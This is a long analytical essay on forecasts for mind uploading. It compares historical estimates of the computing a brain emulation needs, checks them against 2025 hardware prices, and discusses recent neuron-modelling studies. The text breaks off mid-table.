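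Hanson imagines that researchers learn to divide the brain into small units, which could be synapses, cells or clusters of cells. Each unit has a limited number of internal states and ways to interact with its neighbours. The researchers find rules for how a unit's state changes when its neighbours act on it. They then take a real brain apart, record every unit, its state and its connections, and run a model of the whole brain on a computer. If the rules are good enough, the model should respond to inputs with the same kind of outputs as the original, even if it doesn't reproduce every detail.

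He compares this to "porting" software, which means moving a program to a different kind of machine. A programmer can port a program without understanding it, as long as they understand the language it was written in.

The comparison shows why the higher levels of brain organisation might not matter, but it also shows how much work remains. People designed programming languages and wrote manuals for them, whereas neuroscientists have to discover the brain's equivalent by experiment. A programmer also starts with a complete, readable copy of the program. For the brain, that copy is the scan, and Hanson refers readers to Merkle's 1989 report on whether such a scan was feasible.

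Hanson thinks that good enough rules exist because ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, and because brains stay stable when slightly disturbed. He finds it extremely unlikely that quantum gravity plays an important role in the brain, as the physicist Roger Penrose has suggested. Hanson's argument that a model exists is a good one, but he adds that the model "may be hard to find".

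The point about stability is also weaker than it looks. A brain can tolerate small random disturbances because many of them cancel out, but an error in the rule for one type of cell would affect every cell of that type in the same way, so the errors might add up. Hanson himself expects early attempts to fail like this, and suggests that a model that got something like the hormonal control of emotion wrong would probably go mad or try to kill itself.

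He doesn't give a date for any of this. He assumes that a brain model needs 10^15 instructions per second and 10^15 bits of fast memory, but uses these numbers to work out how uploads might live. With the molecular-scale computers that the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler had designed, such a brain would fit inside a human-shaped body seven millimetres tall, think about 260 times faster than a person, and use 16 watts.

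Hanson comes closest to calling uploading inevitable when he discusses money and politics. If human labour is still valuable, he argues, people who fund uploads can expect large profits from the uploads' work. A ban would only delay uploading, because without a world government some country would develop the technology anyway. Computers would keep getting cheaper during the delay, so the eventual change would be more sudden. But the profits depend on uploads coming before de novo AI, as his title assumes. Otherwise, investors could buy the AI's labour without copying anyone.

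### How the idea circulated

The people who discussed uploading in the 1990s knew one another's work. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson thanks Moravec and Hall for comments on drafts, and Merkle for earlier discussions. Joe Strout, who ran a website about uploading, converted the article for the web in 1995, and Kurzweil's website republished it in 2001.

Strout didn't think that cheaper computers alone would make uploading possible. Strout (1997), in *Directions for the Future*, puts the technology "(at least) many decades away" and describes a separate obstacle at almost every step. No scanner combined the necessary resolution with a large enough sample, researchers still traced structures in the images by hand, and the usual artificial neural networks were too simple to reproduce real circuits. Computers were also far too weak. The contents page of Strout's site, *Mind Uploading Home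 Page* (Strout, 2006), lists pages on timelines and hardware for uploading alongside others on personal identity and life after uploading.

Strout placed most work on uploading in what Drexler called theoretical applied science, which involves designing a device that nobody can yet build and checking the design against known physics, chemistry and biology to show that it could exist. Strout asked researchers to state any assumptions they had to make, especially about neuroscience. Such work can show that uploading is possible, but not when anyone will do it. On another page, *Get Involved*, he tried to recruit programmers, physicists and people to read journals for a volunteer research group. Recruiting them makes more sense if uploading depends on people's efforts than if falling prices will bring it about anyway.

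Bostrom (1998) is just as restrained in a draft for the Transhumanist FAQ, an introduction to the movement that wants to extend human abilities through technology. He calls uploading a "hypothetical process" of scanning the synaptic structure of a brain and implementing the same computations on a computer. He suggests nanotechnology for the scan, and says that an upload's sense of time would depend on the speed of its computer. The draft includes no capacity figure, no date, and no claim that hardware prices would determine when uploading came.

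### How far Moravec and Merkle went

Moravec relied on falling prices to forecast intelligent machines, and he expected their software to come from robotics. *After Life* proposes giving robots one ability at a time, roughly in the order in which animals evolved them, with an occasional "peek" at the anatomy of real brains for answers. In the later *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he expected a thousandfold increase in computer power during the 1990s to make robots as competent as reptiles at sensing and moving. Robots that learn like mammals would follow within half a century.

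People upload in *After Life* because they don't want intelligent robots to leave them behind. The surgeon who uploads them is a robot that already understands how human neurons are organised, so in Moravec's account both intelligent machines and that understanding come before uploading. He may have believed that intelligent machines and uploading would both happen, but his price curve gives a date only for the machines.

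Merkle came closer to the argument when he proposed, as a fallback, copying a brain piece by piece without understanding its overall pattern, but he had no date for the molecular imaging this needed. In his scanning report, he assumed that computing would get a hundred times cheaper every decade while the microscopes' beam current stayed the same, which is nearly the opposite of assuming that scanning keeps pace with computing.

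| | Brain's capacity, operations per second | Does scanning keep pace with computing? | Can a copy run without understanding? | Date for uploading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1989 | 10^13 | Gives no trend | No | None |
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^13 to 10^16 | Doesn't assume it | Yes, as a fallback | None |
| Hanson | 10^15, as an illustration | Doesn't claim it | Yes | None |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | Yes | Largely | 2020s |
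| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^19 | Yes | Not in practice | End of the 2030s |

Of these, only Kurzweil's 2001 position contains the whole argument. By 2005 he had given up the idea that a brain could be copied without being understood, and his predicted date was about a decade later.

### Lanier on software

In *One Half a Manifesto*, published in September 2000, the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier disputed the link between hardware and intelligence. He described six beliefs that he thought had become dogma among technologists. One is that Moore's law, which he states as a doubling of speed for a given cost about every 18 months, improves the quality of information systems as well as their quantity.

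Lanier's evidence against this claim was that as processors got faster and memory got cheaper, ordinary programs became slower and more bloated until they had used up the gain. He admitted that this was a little unfair, since speech recognition and translation had improved and engineers were learning to run larger databases and networks. But the core techniques for writing software hadn't kept up with hardware. Lanier saw no evidence that Moore's law was steep enough to overcome this problem without new intellectual achievements that nobody could foresee.

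Lanier also asked whether software is unwieldy because people write it badly or because large programs are unwieldy by nature. Better methods might fix bad programming, but if the difficulty is inherent, a computer with the capacity of a brain could lack software that makes good use of it for a very long time. He thought this was the most important question about humanity's future if the predictions of Kurzweil, Drexler and Moravec had any credibility.

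Kurzweil answered Lanier in *One Half an Argument*, agreeing with his objection to people who dismiss subjective experience. His main example of software progress in *The Singularity Is Near* is speech recognition, a field in which he had founded a company. Between 1985 and 2000, the software's price fell from $5,000 to $50, its vocabulary grew from 1,000 to 100,000 words, and it became able to process continuous speech.

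This shows that software can improve enormously, but Lanier had already accepted that speech recognition was getting better. Kurzweil needed to show that such improvements come on a schedule, which one successful product doesn't do. In a postscript about Kurzweil, Lanier denied that fundamental intellectual achievement was inexorably speeding up.

Lanier's objection has turned out to be a poor prediction about AI built from scratch. Engineers found that the neural networks Kurzweil wrote about in 2024 become much more capable when they are larger and trained on more data, which cheaper computing allows. This success also took new methods, so Lanier was right that hardware alone wouldn't be enough, but he was too pessimistic about what people would do with cheaper hardware.

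For uploading, the objection applies to the software that turns a scan into a model of the brain. People have to write programs that trace neurons through the images, infer the strength of each synapse and correct mistakes in the scan, even if, as Hanson could answer, the program for the mind itself comes from the brain. Merkle's report depended on a tracing program that didn't exist. Faster computers let such programs run on more data, but somebody has to make them accurate first.

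### Myers on the brain's biology

Kurzweil had reasoned that because the genome is small, the brain's initial design can't contain much information. The biologist PZ Myers replied in 2010 that the genome specifies proteins and isn't a program for the brain. The brain develops through a long sequence of interactions among those proteins, among cells, and between the growing organism and its surroundings. Someone with only the genome would have to work out all of those interactions to get from it to a brain.

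Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to derive the brain from the genome. He had used the genome's size to estimate an upper limit on the complexity of the brain's initial design, and he expected researchers to learn the design by studying brains.

Kurzweil was right that Myers had partly attacked a method Kurzweil didn't propose. But Kurzweil's limit applies to the length of the instructions, and short instructions can be very hard to follow without knowing the chemistry they rely on. The dispute also matters less for uploading than for AI modelled on the brain, because an upload has to reproduce what a particular adult has learned, which the genome doesn't contain.

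Myers wrote about uploading directly in later posts. In *We'll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (2015), he agreed with the neuroscientist Kenneth D. Miller, who had argued in the *New York Times* that even a complete connectome would be only a first step toward reconstructing a mind. Researchers had mapped only a tiny piece of brain by then. Miller argued mainly from the brain's complexity, which Myers said was only part of his own reasoning.

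Myers made another, weaker objection in *and everyone gets a robot pony* (2012), arguing that speeding up a simulated brain would disrupt the interactions inside it. A commenter, Andrew G., who had no sympathy for uploaders either, replied that those interactions are part of the simulation, so they all speed up together. He added that holding a simulation to real time is harder than letting it run as fast as the processor allows. His reply seems right for everything inside the model, but the body and the outside world would still move at their usual speed, which is why Hanson gave his fast uploads tiny bodies.

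### Allen and Greaves on the complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045. According to the outline in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they noted that such AI needs software as well as hardware, and that people could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They thought that understanding the brain in detail by 2045 would require science to speed up massively.

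They expected the opposite because of what they called the complexity brake. The more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. According to a passage in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), a closer look at the brain reveals more variation among neurons, so understanding it gets harder as researchers learn more. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes their comparison of the brain with a computer, which contains billions of identical transistors, whereas evolution shaped every structure in the brain to do a particular thing.

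Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that month. He argued that the genome is far too small to specify every structure in the brain separately, so most of the brain must consist of repeated patterns. He also denied that software lags behind hardware, citing a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000.

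The point about the genome is evidence against the claim that every structure has its own design. But repeated patterns can develop differently with use, so two circuits with the same origin may have to be recorded separately. The planning example shows that algorithms can improve faster than hardware on a well-defined problem where everyone can check the answer, but someone modelling a neuron often doesn't know which parts of its behaviour matter.

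Lincoln Cannon, a writer on religion and technology, gave a different reply in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), arguing that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. This is Hanson's porting argument, and it answers Allen and Greaves only to the extent that their case depends on the need to understand how the brain thinks.

Their brake also applies to the small parts of the brain, which anyone copying a brain still has to study. In the passage that Kling quotes, they ask what it would take to understand the brain thoroughly "at a micro level". Hanson's method needs a good model of every kind of small unit. If there are a few hundred kinds and each follows a simple rule, researchers could finish the job even if progress slowed. If they keep finding more variation as they look closer, they will need more rules, and they will save much less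 work by not having to understand the whole brain. The brake is a general observation about science with no measured rate behind it, so it gives a reason to distrust Kurzweil's date but can't provide a better one.

### What $1,000 buys

The price premise is the easiest to check. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card released in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, performs about 10^14 floating-point operations per second on 32-bit numbers, or about 5 × 10^13 per $1,000.

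Moravec expected a $1,000 computer to reach 10^14 instructions per second before 2030. If one floating-point operation counts as one of his instructions, he was nearly right, because a graphics card at about that price reached about half that speed in 2025.

Kurzweil's forecast looks worse. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second around 2020, or in 2025 with ordinary processors. In 32-bit arithmetic, the card falls short of that by a factor of about 190 per $1,000, or 7.6 doublings. Nvidia also rates the card at about 3.4 × 10^15 operations per second on 4-bit numbers, with a shortcut that skips some of the zeros. If those operations count, the shortfall per $1,000 drops to a factor of about six, or 2.6 doublings.

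Kurzweil would have had some justification for counting 4-bit operations, since his 2001 forecast included only the less demanding kind of calculation that a simulated connection performs. But a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and Moravec allowed eight bits for the state of a single synapse. Kurzweil was therefore too early by either a few years or more than a decade, depending on the number format used.

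According to *How to upload a mind in three not so easy steps*, the 10^15 operations per second that many researchers attribute to the brain are comparable to one high-end graphics processor of 2023. This comparison looks favourable because it counts operations on the short, low-precision numbers used for neural networks, the only kind with which processors of that year reached 10^15 per second. Those that did so with 16-bit numbers were data-centre chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars.

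Merkle's assumption of a hundredfold fall in price per decade can be tested over a longer period. The specialised chip in his 1989 budget, including its circuit board and other parts, provides 4 × 10^8 operations per second per $1,000. The table's 2009 figure comes from the $500 graphics processor Hall mentioned.

| Year | Hardware | Operations per second for $1,000 | Merkle's trend from 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
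| 1989 | Specialised image-processing chip | 4 × 10^8 | 4 × 10^8 |
| 2009 | Graphics processor | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^12 |
| 2025 | Graphics card, 32-bit numbers | 5 × 10^13 | 6 × 10^15 |
| 2025 | Same card, 4-bit numbers | 1.7 × 10^15 | 6 × 10^15 |

The trend held almost exactly for twenty years. After 2009, 32-bit computing per dollar grew about 13-fold in sixteen years, a doubling every 4.3 years, while Merkle's rate would have given 1,600-fold growth. If the 2025 figure is for 4-bit numbers instead, the growth is about 420-fold, a doubling every 22 months, but much of that comes from less precise arithmetic. These rates are rough because they are based on list prices for single products. Adjusting for inflation would raise the 2025 figures by a factor of two or three compared with 1989, but they would still be below the trend.

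Such large changes in the doubling time undermine the argument's use of the word "steadily". Starting from the 32-bit figure for 2025, the computing power that $1,000 buys would reach 10^16 in about 2036 at Merkle's rate, but not until the late 2050s at the rate since 2009.

Memory has fallen further behind. Moravec expected a computer with 100 million MIPS to have about 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, so holding 100 terabytes would take more than 3,000 cards, costing about $6 million. Hanson's 10^15 bits would take nearly 4,000. Slower memory is far cheaper, but it can't supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy, and Hanson specified fast memory for his brain model.

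The price matters much less for an institution. In 2022 the American supercomputer Frontier passed 10^18 operations per second on 64-bit numbers. That is a hundred times Kurzweil's figure for a human-level machine and the bottom of the range that Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop favoured for an emulation. The largest requirements in that range are still out of reach, but the computing power that Moravec, Merkle and Hanson thought necessary has been available for years to anyone with a large enough budget.

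### Where cheap hardware has not been enough

Merkle's scanning project directly tests whether cheap computing is enough to bring about uploading. At 2009 graphics processor prices, the computing he specified for image analysis would have cost about $35 million, close to the $34 million he had predicted. The whole project, including the microscopes and everything else on his list, would have cost less than his limit of $1 billion. His price forecast was right, but nobody has mapped a human brain. The project also needed a machine to cut sections far larger than any cut before and a program to trace neurons without help, and cheaper chips didn't provide either.

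Cheap hardware has not been enough to upload smaller brains either. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one graphics processor performs enough operations for a simple model of a mouse brain, yet nobody has uploaded a mouse. Merkle's report puts the number of nerve cells in a nematode worm at 338. At Moravec's 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, simulating the whole animal would take about a third of 1 MIPS, which $1,000 bought in 1990. Researchers already had the worm's wiring diagram, but they lacked a good enough model of how each of its cells behaves, which Hanson's method requires.

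A researcher can therefore believe in uploading and still reject the calculated date. In 2025 Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist* relayed an article by a perception researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology. He fully expects uploading to happen one day, but would be shocked to see it within a hundred years. He thinks researchers don't yet have the computing power for it, "much less the scientific knowledge".

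## How much of the brain's detail a copy must keep

Hanson's method requires a good model of every small unit in the brain, but he left open how small those units have to be. The choice can change the computing requirement by many powers of ten. The requirement also depends on what the program is for. A program that only has to do the brain's work can skip any detail that doesn't affect the results, but a copy of one person has to keep whatever makes that person's brain respond differently from everyone else's. Nobody knows how much of the biology that includes.

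### Two estimates for one retina

John Stevens's estimate in the April 1985 issue of the computer magazine *BYTE* makes the retina look far harder to match than Moravec thought. A commenter later quoted it in an online discussion of Moravec's 1998 paper. Stevens wrote that a complete simulation of 10 milliseconds of one retinal nerve cell's activity would require solving about 500 simultaneous differential equations 100 times, which would take at least several minutes on a Cray, then the most powerful kind of computer. The retina has 10 million or more such cells, so simulating 10 milliseconds of all of them would take at least 100 years.

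A Cray of the period performed something like 10^8 operations per second. If "several minutes" means five, then:

10^8 operations per second × 300 seconds / 0.01 seconds = 3 × 10^12 operations per second for one cell

Ten million cells would need 3 × 10^19 calculations per second. Moravec's figure for the whole retina is 10^9, or ten Crays. The estimates differ by a factor of 30 billion, or 35 doublings, which would take 52 years if computing power doubles every 18 months.

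Stevens and Moravec could both be right about the computing power needed, because they were estimating different things. Stevens's equations describe the mechanism of a cell, down to the voltages and currents in each part, while Moravec's program reproduces the function of the retina, giving the same output without modelling the cells.

Stevens's figure is also high for what it describes. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published the standard equations for the electrical behaviour of nerve membrane in 1952. By a count that Sandberg and Bostrom cite, these equations take about 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond for each small section of a cell. Each section has four equations, so 500 equations would cover 125 sections and need 1.5 × 10^8 operations per second, which is 1/20,000 of the rate that Stevens's Cray time implies. One possible reason for the difference is that a general-purpose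 solver treats every equation as if it might depend on all the others, whereas each section of a neuron exchanges current only with its neighbours. Even at the lower rate, 10 million cells would need 1.5 × 10^15 operations per second, over a million times Moravec's figure.

### What counts as a successful copy

Sandberg and Bostrom give a formal version of the difference between replacing a function and copying a mechanism. A brain has a state x, which changes from moment to moment according to a rule f that also depends on the input I, and it produces an output O:

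x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A program with its own state X and rules F and G simulates the brain if it starts in nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and keeps producing nearly the same outputs. It is an emulation if F is also identical to the brain's rule f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Moravec's retina program could be a simulation, but it has far too few states to be an emulation.

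No copy of a brain could pass either test for long if the test were applied strictly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny difference at the start grows until the outputs no longer match. But brains are noisy, and a person can still think coherently when a few spikes arrive at slightly different times. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, in which the model's errors must be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy may then do something the original didn't, as long as the original could have done it. This standard works for random errors but not for systematic ones, such as a wrong rule for one type of cell.

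They also distinguish several degrees of success. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn whatever people can learn, but it needn't resemble anyone in particular. An "individual" emulation behaves more like one particular brain than like any other and keeps most of that person's memories and skills. They set aside whether such a copy would be conscious or be the same person as the original.

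The generic emulation matters for forecasts because it could do human work without being an upload of any particular person. Its builders could fill gaps in a scan with typical wiring, since the brain repeats many of its patterns. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that deviations from those patterns may be what distinguishes one person from another. Filling gaps this way could therefore be harmless in a generic emulation but erase the person an upload is meant to preserve.

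Sandberg and Bostrom expect that a copy with fixed synapses would be severely confused and unable to form new long-term memories, so the model needs the rules by which synapses change as well as their present strengths. Existing models of those rules range from a single adjustable number per synapse to chemical networks of more than 30 substances. Sandberg and Bostrom think one number is very likely too few and that a handful would cover most of what experimenters have observed.

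### Whether a modeller can ignore the smallest parts

Modelling a brain without modelling its atoms relies on what physicists call scale separation, which means that a system's large-scale behaviour isn't sensitive to smaller-scale details. For example, a program that emulates an old computer can work with bits and ignore the currents in the transistors. Turbulent fluids lack this separation. Small eddies affect large ones, so nobody can predict the flow exactly without simulating both.

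Sandberg and Bostrom think a modeller might be able to stop at the synapse, replacing its chemistry with a simple rule for how it passes on signals and changes strength. The modeller might instead need to track the concentration of each chemical, but not its individual molecules. They think modelling only the activity of small columns of neurons is less likely to be enough. If no scale above the atoms is enough, they say, whole brain emulation isn't feasible. Builders of de novo AI don't face this problem, because their programs don't have to follow the brain's behaviour at any scale.

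The evidence they collected is better at ruling out coarse models than at showing how fine a model has to be. Stimulating a single neuron could influence an animal's decision about what it sensed, which counts against models that average over groups of neurons. Some synapses grow stronger or weaker depending on the order in which spikes arrive, with a precision of less than 5 milliseconds, so a model that records only average firing rates would get these changes wrong. Dendrites combine signals in ways that a model can't reproduce if its neurons have no internal structure.

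The case for chemical detail is weaker. Researchers have identified about 200 chemicals involved in changing the strength of synapses, but many may be backup routes for a few basic functions, in which case modeling those functions would be enough. Some long-lasting changes also require genes to switch on, and nobody knew whether a model could reproduce those changes without including the genes.

### The levels of detail in the 2008 roadmap

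Sandberg and Bostrom adapted a scale of eleven levels from John Fiala, one of the participants in their 2007 workshop. It starts with large functional modules and ends with quantum interactions between molecules. For most levels they calculate the requirement in the same way:

operations per second = number of items × operations per update × updates per second

In an informal poll, most participants thought an emulation would need one of the following three levels:

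- **A spiking neural network** models each neuron's firing and each synapse's current state. There are 10^15 connections, each taking 10 operations per update and 1,000 updates per second. Sandberg and Bostrom give the total as 10^18 operations per second.
- **Electrophysiology** adds the currents through the membrane. It divides the neurons into 10^15 compartments, short sections in which the voltage is nearly uniform. A thousand operations per update and 10,000 updates per second make 10^22.
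- **The metabolome** adds the concentrations of about 100 chemicals in each of 10^16 smaller compartments. With the same operations and updates, the total is 10^25.

Some of this arithmetic is wrong. The numbers for the spiking network multiply to 10^19 rather than 10^18, which would add four to six years to the date. For electrophysiology, Sandberg and Bostrom say the thousand operations cover one millisecond, but they count them ten times per millisecond. Counting them once lowers the total to 10^21. Their survey of published estimates contains a larger error in the other direction. It gives only 1.2 × 10^18 for a brain of Hodgkin–Huxley compartments, apparently because they treated the operations needed for a millisecond as enough for a second. The corrected figure is 1.2 × 10^21.

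The figure for the metabolome is probably too high, because it is based on updating every chemical concentration as often as the membrane voltage. Chemical processes in neurons take anywhere from less than a millisecond to weeks. If a model could update most of the concentrations 100 times a second, it would need closer to 10^23.

Opinion at the workshop wasn't unanimous. Two participants thought a coarser model might do. Two others thought some parts of an early emulation might have to include protein complexes and their positions in the cell, which would take 10^27 to 10^30 operations per second, though most of a mature emulation could run as a spiking network or an electrophysiological model. Fiala thought capturing an individual brain would take at least a spiking network, and others said it would take an electrophysiological model. The thirteen listed participants included Hanson and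 Merkle. Their answers to the poll were informed guesses, and people who attend a workshop on brain emulation are probably more optimistic about it than most neuroscientists.

Sandberg and Bostrom classify Moravec's estimate as a model of groups of neurons, which is coarser than the minimum detail Fiala sets for copying an individual. This fits Moravec's caveat that 1,000 instructions per second are probably too few to simulate a neuron.

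Coarser models need less computing but more understanding of the brain, whereas simulating molecules takes mostly physics and an enormous amount of simple data. This trade-off is a serious problem for the argument that uploading only has to wait for hardware, because the low capacity figures come from programs written by people who understood the function they were reproducing. Copying a brain without that understanding tends to require a more detailed model, and therefore more computing.

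### The hardware dates

For each level of detail, Sandberg and Bostrom give two dates when $1 million would buy enough processing power. The earlier date is based on the trend in supercomputers and the later one on the trend in ordinary computers. The dates are 2019 and 2042 for the spiking network, 2033 and 2068 for electrophysiology, and 2044 and 2087 for the metabolome. A model of every molecule would need 10^43 operations per second, which $1 million would not buy until 2111 or 2201.

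The earliest date has passed, and the forecast was wrong. In 2020 Carlsmith noted that a V100, a processor widely used for AI, performed about 10^14 operations per second and cost around $10,000. A million dollars therefore bought about 10^16 operations per second, a hundredth of what the spiking network needs. In 2025 the same sum bought 500 of Nvidia's RTX 5090 cards, which together perform 5 × 10^16 operations per second on 32-bit numbers, still a twentieth of what is needed. If 32-bit computing per dollar keeps doubling every 4.3 years, as it has since 2009, a million dollars will buy enough in about 2044, close to the later date.

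The forecast for a larger budget was more accurate. With $1 billion to spend, the date for the spiking network moves to 2008 on the trend in supercomputers and 2023 on the trend in ordinary computers. The supercomputer Frontier, which cost about $600 million, passed 10^18 operations per second in 2022, so for this level the trend in ordinary computers was a good guide and the trend in supercomputers was much too optimistic. The electrophysiology level would need 10,000 Frontiers, or 1,000 with the corrected figure.

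The 500 graphics cards fall short on memory by much more than on speed. They have 16 terabytes of fast memory between them, and a spiking network needs 8,000, or 500 times as much. Sandberg and Bostrom had expected memory to be the easier requirement to meet, with $1 million buying enough for a spiking network by 2019.

An upload would also need a simulated body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating the body's muscles takes about 10^14 operations per second and that a convincing environment for all the senses takes several times as much. This is small enough to ignore if the brain takes 10^18, but if Moravec's estimate for the brain is right, the environment would need several times as much computing power as the brain.

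### What running simulations cost

Sandberg and Bostrom describe a 2007 simulation of 8 million simple spiking neurons, each with 6,300 synapses that could change strength, on an IBM Blue Gene computer with 4,096 processors. It ran ten times slower than real time. A machine of that size had a nominal capacity of about 1.15 × 10^13 operations per second, so running in real time would have required about 14 million operations per second per neuron. For 10^11 neurons, that comes to 1.4 × 10^18, very close to the estimated requirement for a spiking network.

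Another group simulated 22 million neurons with six compartments each. One second of activity took 5,942 seconds to simulate on a machine with a similar capacity, so running in real time would have required about 3 billion operations per second for each neuron. A whole brain would need 3 × 10^20 operations per second, even though these neurons had only about 500 synapses each. More detailed neurons increased the computation required about 200-fold.

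These numbers measure the capacity of the machine, and much of that capacity may have gone unused while processors waited for data. A better program could therefore do the same work on less hardware. Eugene Izhikevich greatly reduced the computation needed for the neuron model itself. He compared models by how many of about twenty features of real firing they reproduce, such as bursts and adaptation to a steady input. His own two-equation model reproduces 21 and takes 13 operations to simulate a millisecond, while the Hodgkin–Huxley equations can reproduce 19 and take 1,200. But he derived his model by mathematically analysing what the longer equations do, which again requires understanding. The model also treats the neuron as a single point and leaves out the dendrites.

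### Carlsmith's estimate of what is enough to do the brain's tasks

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to gather evidence about how much computing would be enough. The mechanistic method estimates how many operations it takes to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to perform its tasks. The functional method scales up an estimate for one part of the brain, as Moravec did. The limit method bases its estimate on energy, using the minimum physically needed to erase a bit. The communication method, which he discusses only briefly, estimates computing capacity from how much information moves around the brain.

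Carlsmith relies most on the mechanistic method, from which he estimates that a capacity between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second is plausibly sufficient. He thinks 10^15 is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, and he gives a probability of less than 10% that more than 10^21 is needed.

Carlsmith stresses that the science is far from settled. He is a philosopher by training, and he suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him were more sympathetic to low figures than neuroscientists in general. He adds that it's easier to show that some amount of computing is enough than to show that it is necessary, because someone might find a more efficient method. AI Impacts quotes a conclusion similar to Carlsmith's from Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler compared AI systems with the parts of the brain that do similar jobs and concluded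 that 10^15 operations per second exceeds the brain's "basic functional capacity".

None of this is an estimate for uploading, because a system could match human performance on tasks without having any person's memories. Even his mechanistic method can leave out any detail that doesn't affect performance.

The distance between his 10^15 and the roadmap's 10^18 nevertheless has little to do with copying a person. Carlsmith counts operations when a spike arrives at a synapse, which happens once a second or less on average. The roadmap's figure updates every synapse 1,000 times a second whether or not anything has happened. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves give a formula for a more economical program, which updates each neuron at regular intervals and each synapse only when a spike reaches it:

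cost per second = (update cost × neurons / time step) + (spike cost × firing rate × neurons × synapses per neuron)

With 10^11 neurons and a time step of 0.1 milliseconds, a simulation makes 10^15 neuron updates per second. If each neuron has 10,000 synapses and spikes once per second, it also makes 10^15 synapse updates per second. At 10 operations per update, the total is 2 × 10^16 operations per second, a fiftieth of their figure for the spiking network. The State of Brain Emulation Report of 2025 also implies a lower figure. It estimates that a simple model of a mouse brain needs 10^14 operations per second. A mouse has about a thousandth as many synapses as a human, so a human brain would need about 10^17.

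At this level of detail, a copy of a particular person takes no more computing to run than a generic brain of the same size, because the program does the same arithmetic on different numbers. The copy also needs the right 10^15 connections and their strengths, which only a scan can supply. It would need much more computing only if the person depends on the currents and chemistry that a generic brain could do without.

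### Newer models of the retina

Carlsmith also looked again at the retina, using neural networks trained to predict what retinal cells do. Estimates based on these networks were higher than those like Moravec's. He treated them as very weak evidence, weaker than the estimates from the visual cortex, which he took as a slight sign that his range wasn't much too low.

Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023) describe a network of this kind in *Interpreting the Retinal Neural Code for Natural Scenes*. They showed natural scenes to salamander retinas, recorded the ganglion cells, and trained a three-layer network to predict the firing. The network also reproduced effects earlier researchers had found with artificial images, such as a response that runs ahead of a moving object and a burst of firing when regular flashes stop. A plain edge or motion detector produces neither effect, so Moravec's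 100 instructions leave out part of what the retina does.

Such networks need more computation because each filter takes many multiplications. A filter that covers a patch of 15 by 15 points over the last 40 frames needs 9,000 multiplications to produce one number, 90 times Moravec's allowance for a whole detection, and a network has many filters. The computation these networks use is an upper limit on what the function requires. Nobody designed them to minimize it, and a smaller program might predict the same firing.

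The salamander network apparently learned some of the retina's mechanism as well as its function. Its builders trained it only on the retina's output, yet some of its internal units behaved like real cells in the retina's middle layers, which they had recorded separately. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to copy brain tissue by recording its activity, although the retina is unusually accessible and its inputs are easy to control.

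### A deep network for one neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, applied the same idea to a single cell. They started with a detailed computer model of a large neuron from a rat's cortex that included its branching dendrites and many types of ion channel. They fed the model random patterns of spikes at about 1,300 synapses and recorded its voltage and output spikes. They trained artificial neural networks to predict this output, millisecond by millisecond, from the recent inputs.

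A network needed five to eight layers to match the neuron well. One successful version had seven layers of 128 units and used about 150 milliseconds of past input. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors, channels whose response to a signal depends on the local voltage, one hidden layer was enough. Most of the difficulty therefore came from the way these receptors let nearby synapses on a dendrite reinforce one another.

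The cost for a whole brain follows from the size of the network. If its layers share the 150 milliseconds evenly, it performs about 6 million multiplications and as many additions for each millisecond, or 1.2 × 10^10 operations per second. For 86 billion neurons:

1.2 × 10^10 × 8.6 × 10^10 = 10^21 operations per second

That is a million times Carlsmith's central figure and about the same as the corrected figure for electrophysiology. The brain does not necessarily need this much, because most neurons are smaller than the one in the study, and the depth of the network depends partly on the kind of network the researchers chose.

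In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman, Martius and colleagues (2024) later matched the same model neuron with fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, where the deep network had millions. They gave their model slowly fading internal memories and a separate stage for the dendritic branches, so it didn't have to learn those features from scratch. At one multiplication and one addition for each number every millisecond, a whole brain would need about 2 × 10^18 operations per second, roughly 600 times less than with the deep network. In *What Makes Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons Functionally Complex*, Aizenbud, Yoeli, Beniaguev and colleagues (2024) found that models of human neurons are harder to imitate than models of rat neurons, which would push the estimate up. They attributed the difference mainly to human neurons' larger, more elaborate dendrites and stronger NMDA effects.

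These studies suggest that an upload might run a compact program for each neuron instead of simulating all the currents inside it. But the programs imitate a computer model, so they can't be more accurate than that model. The synapses in the 2021 study also had fixed strengths, so the network learned how a neuron responds but not how it changes with experience. A copy would also need a separate set of numbers for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Nobody can record the inputs and outputs of that many cells, so the numbers would have to come from a scan.

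### The figures side by side

The table gives each estimate for a whole human brain. Estimates marked "scaled up" are results for one cell or for a mouse, multiplied to match the size of the human brain.

| What it would reproduce | Operations per second | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The output of groups of neurons, using efficient programs | 10^14 | Moravec, 1998 |
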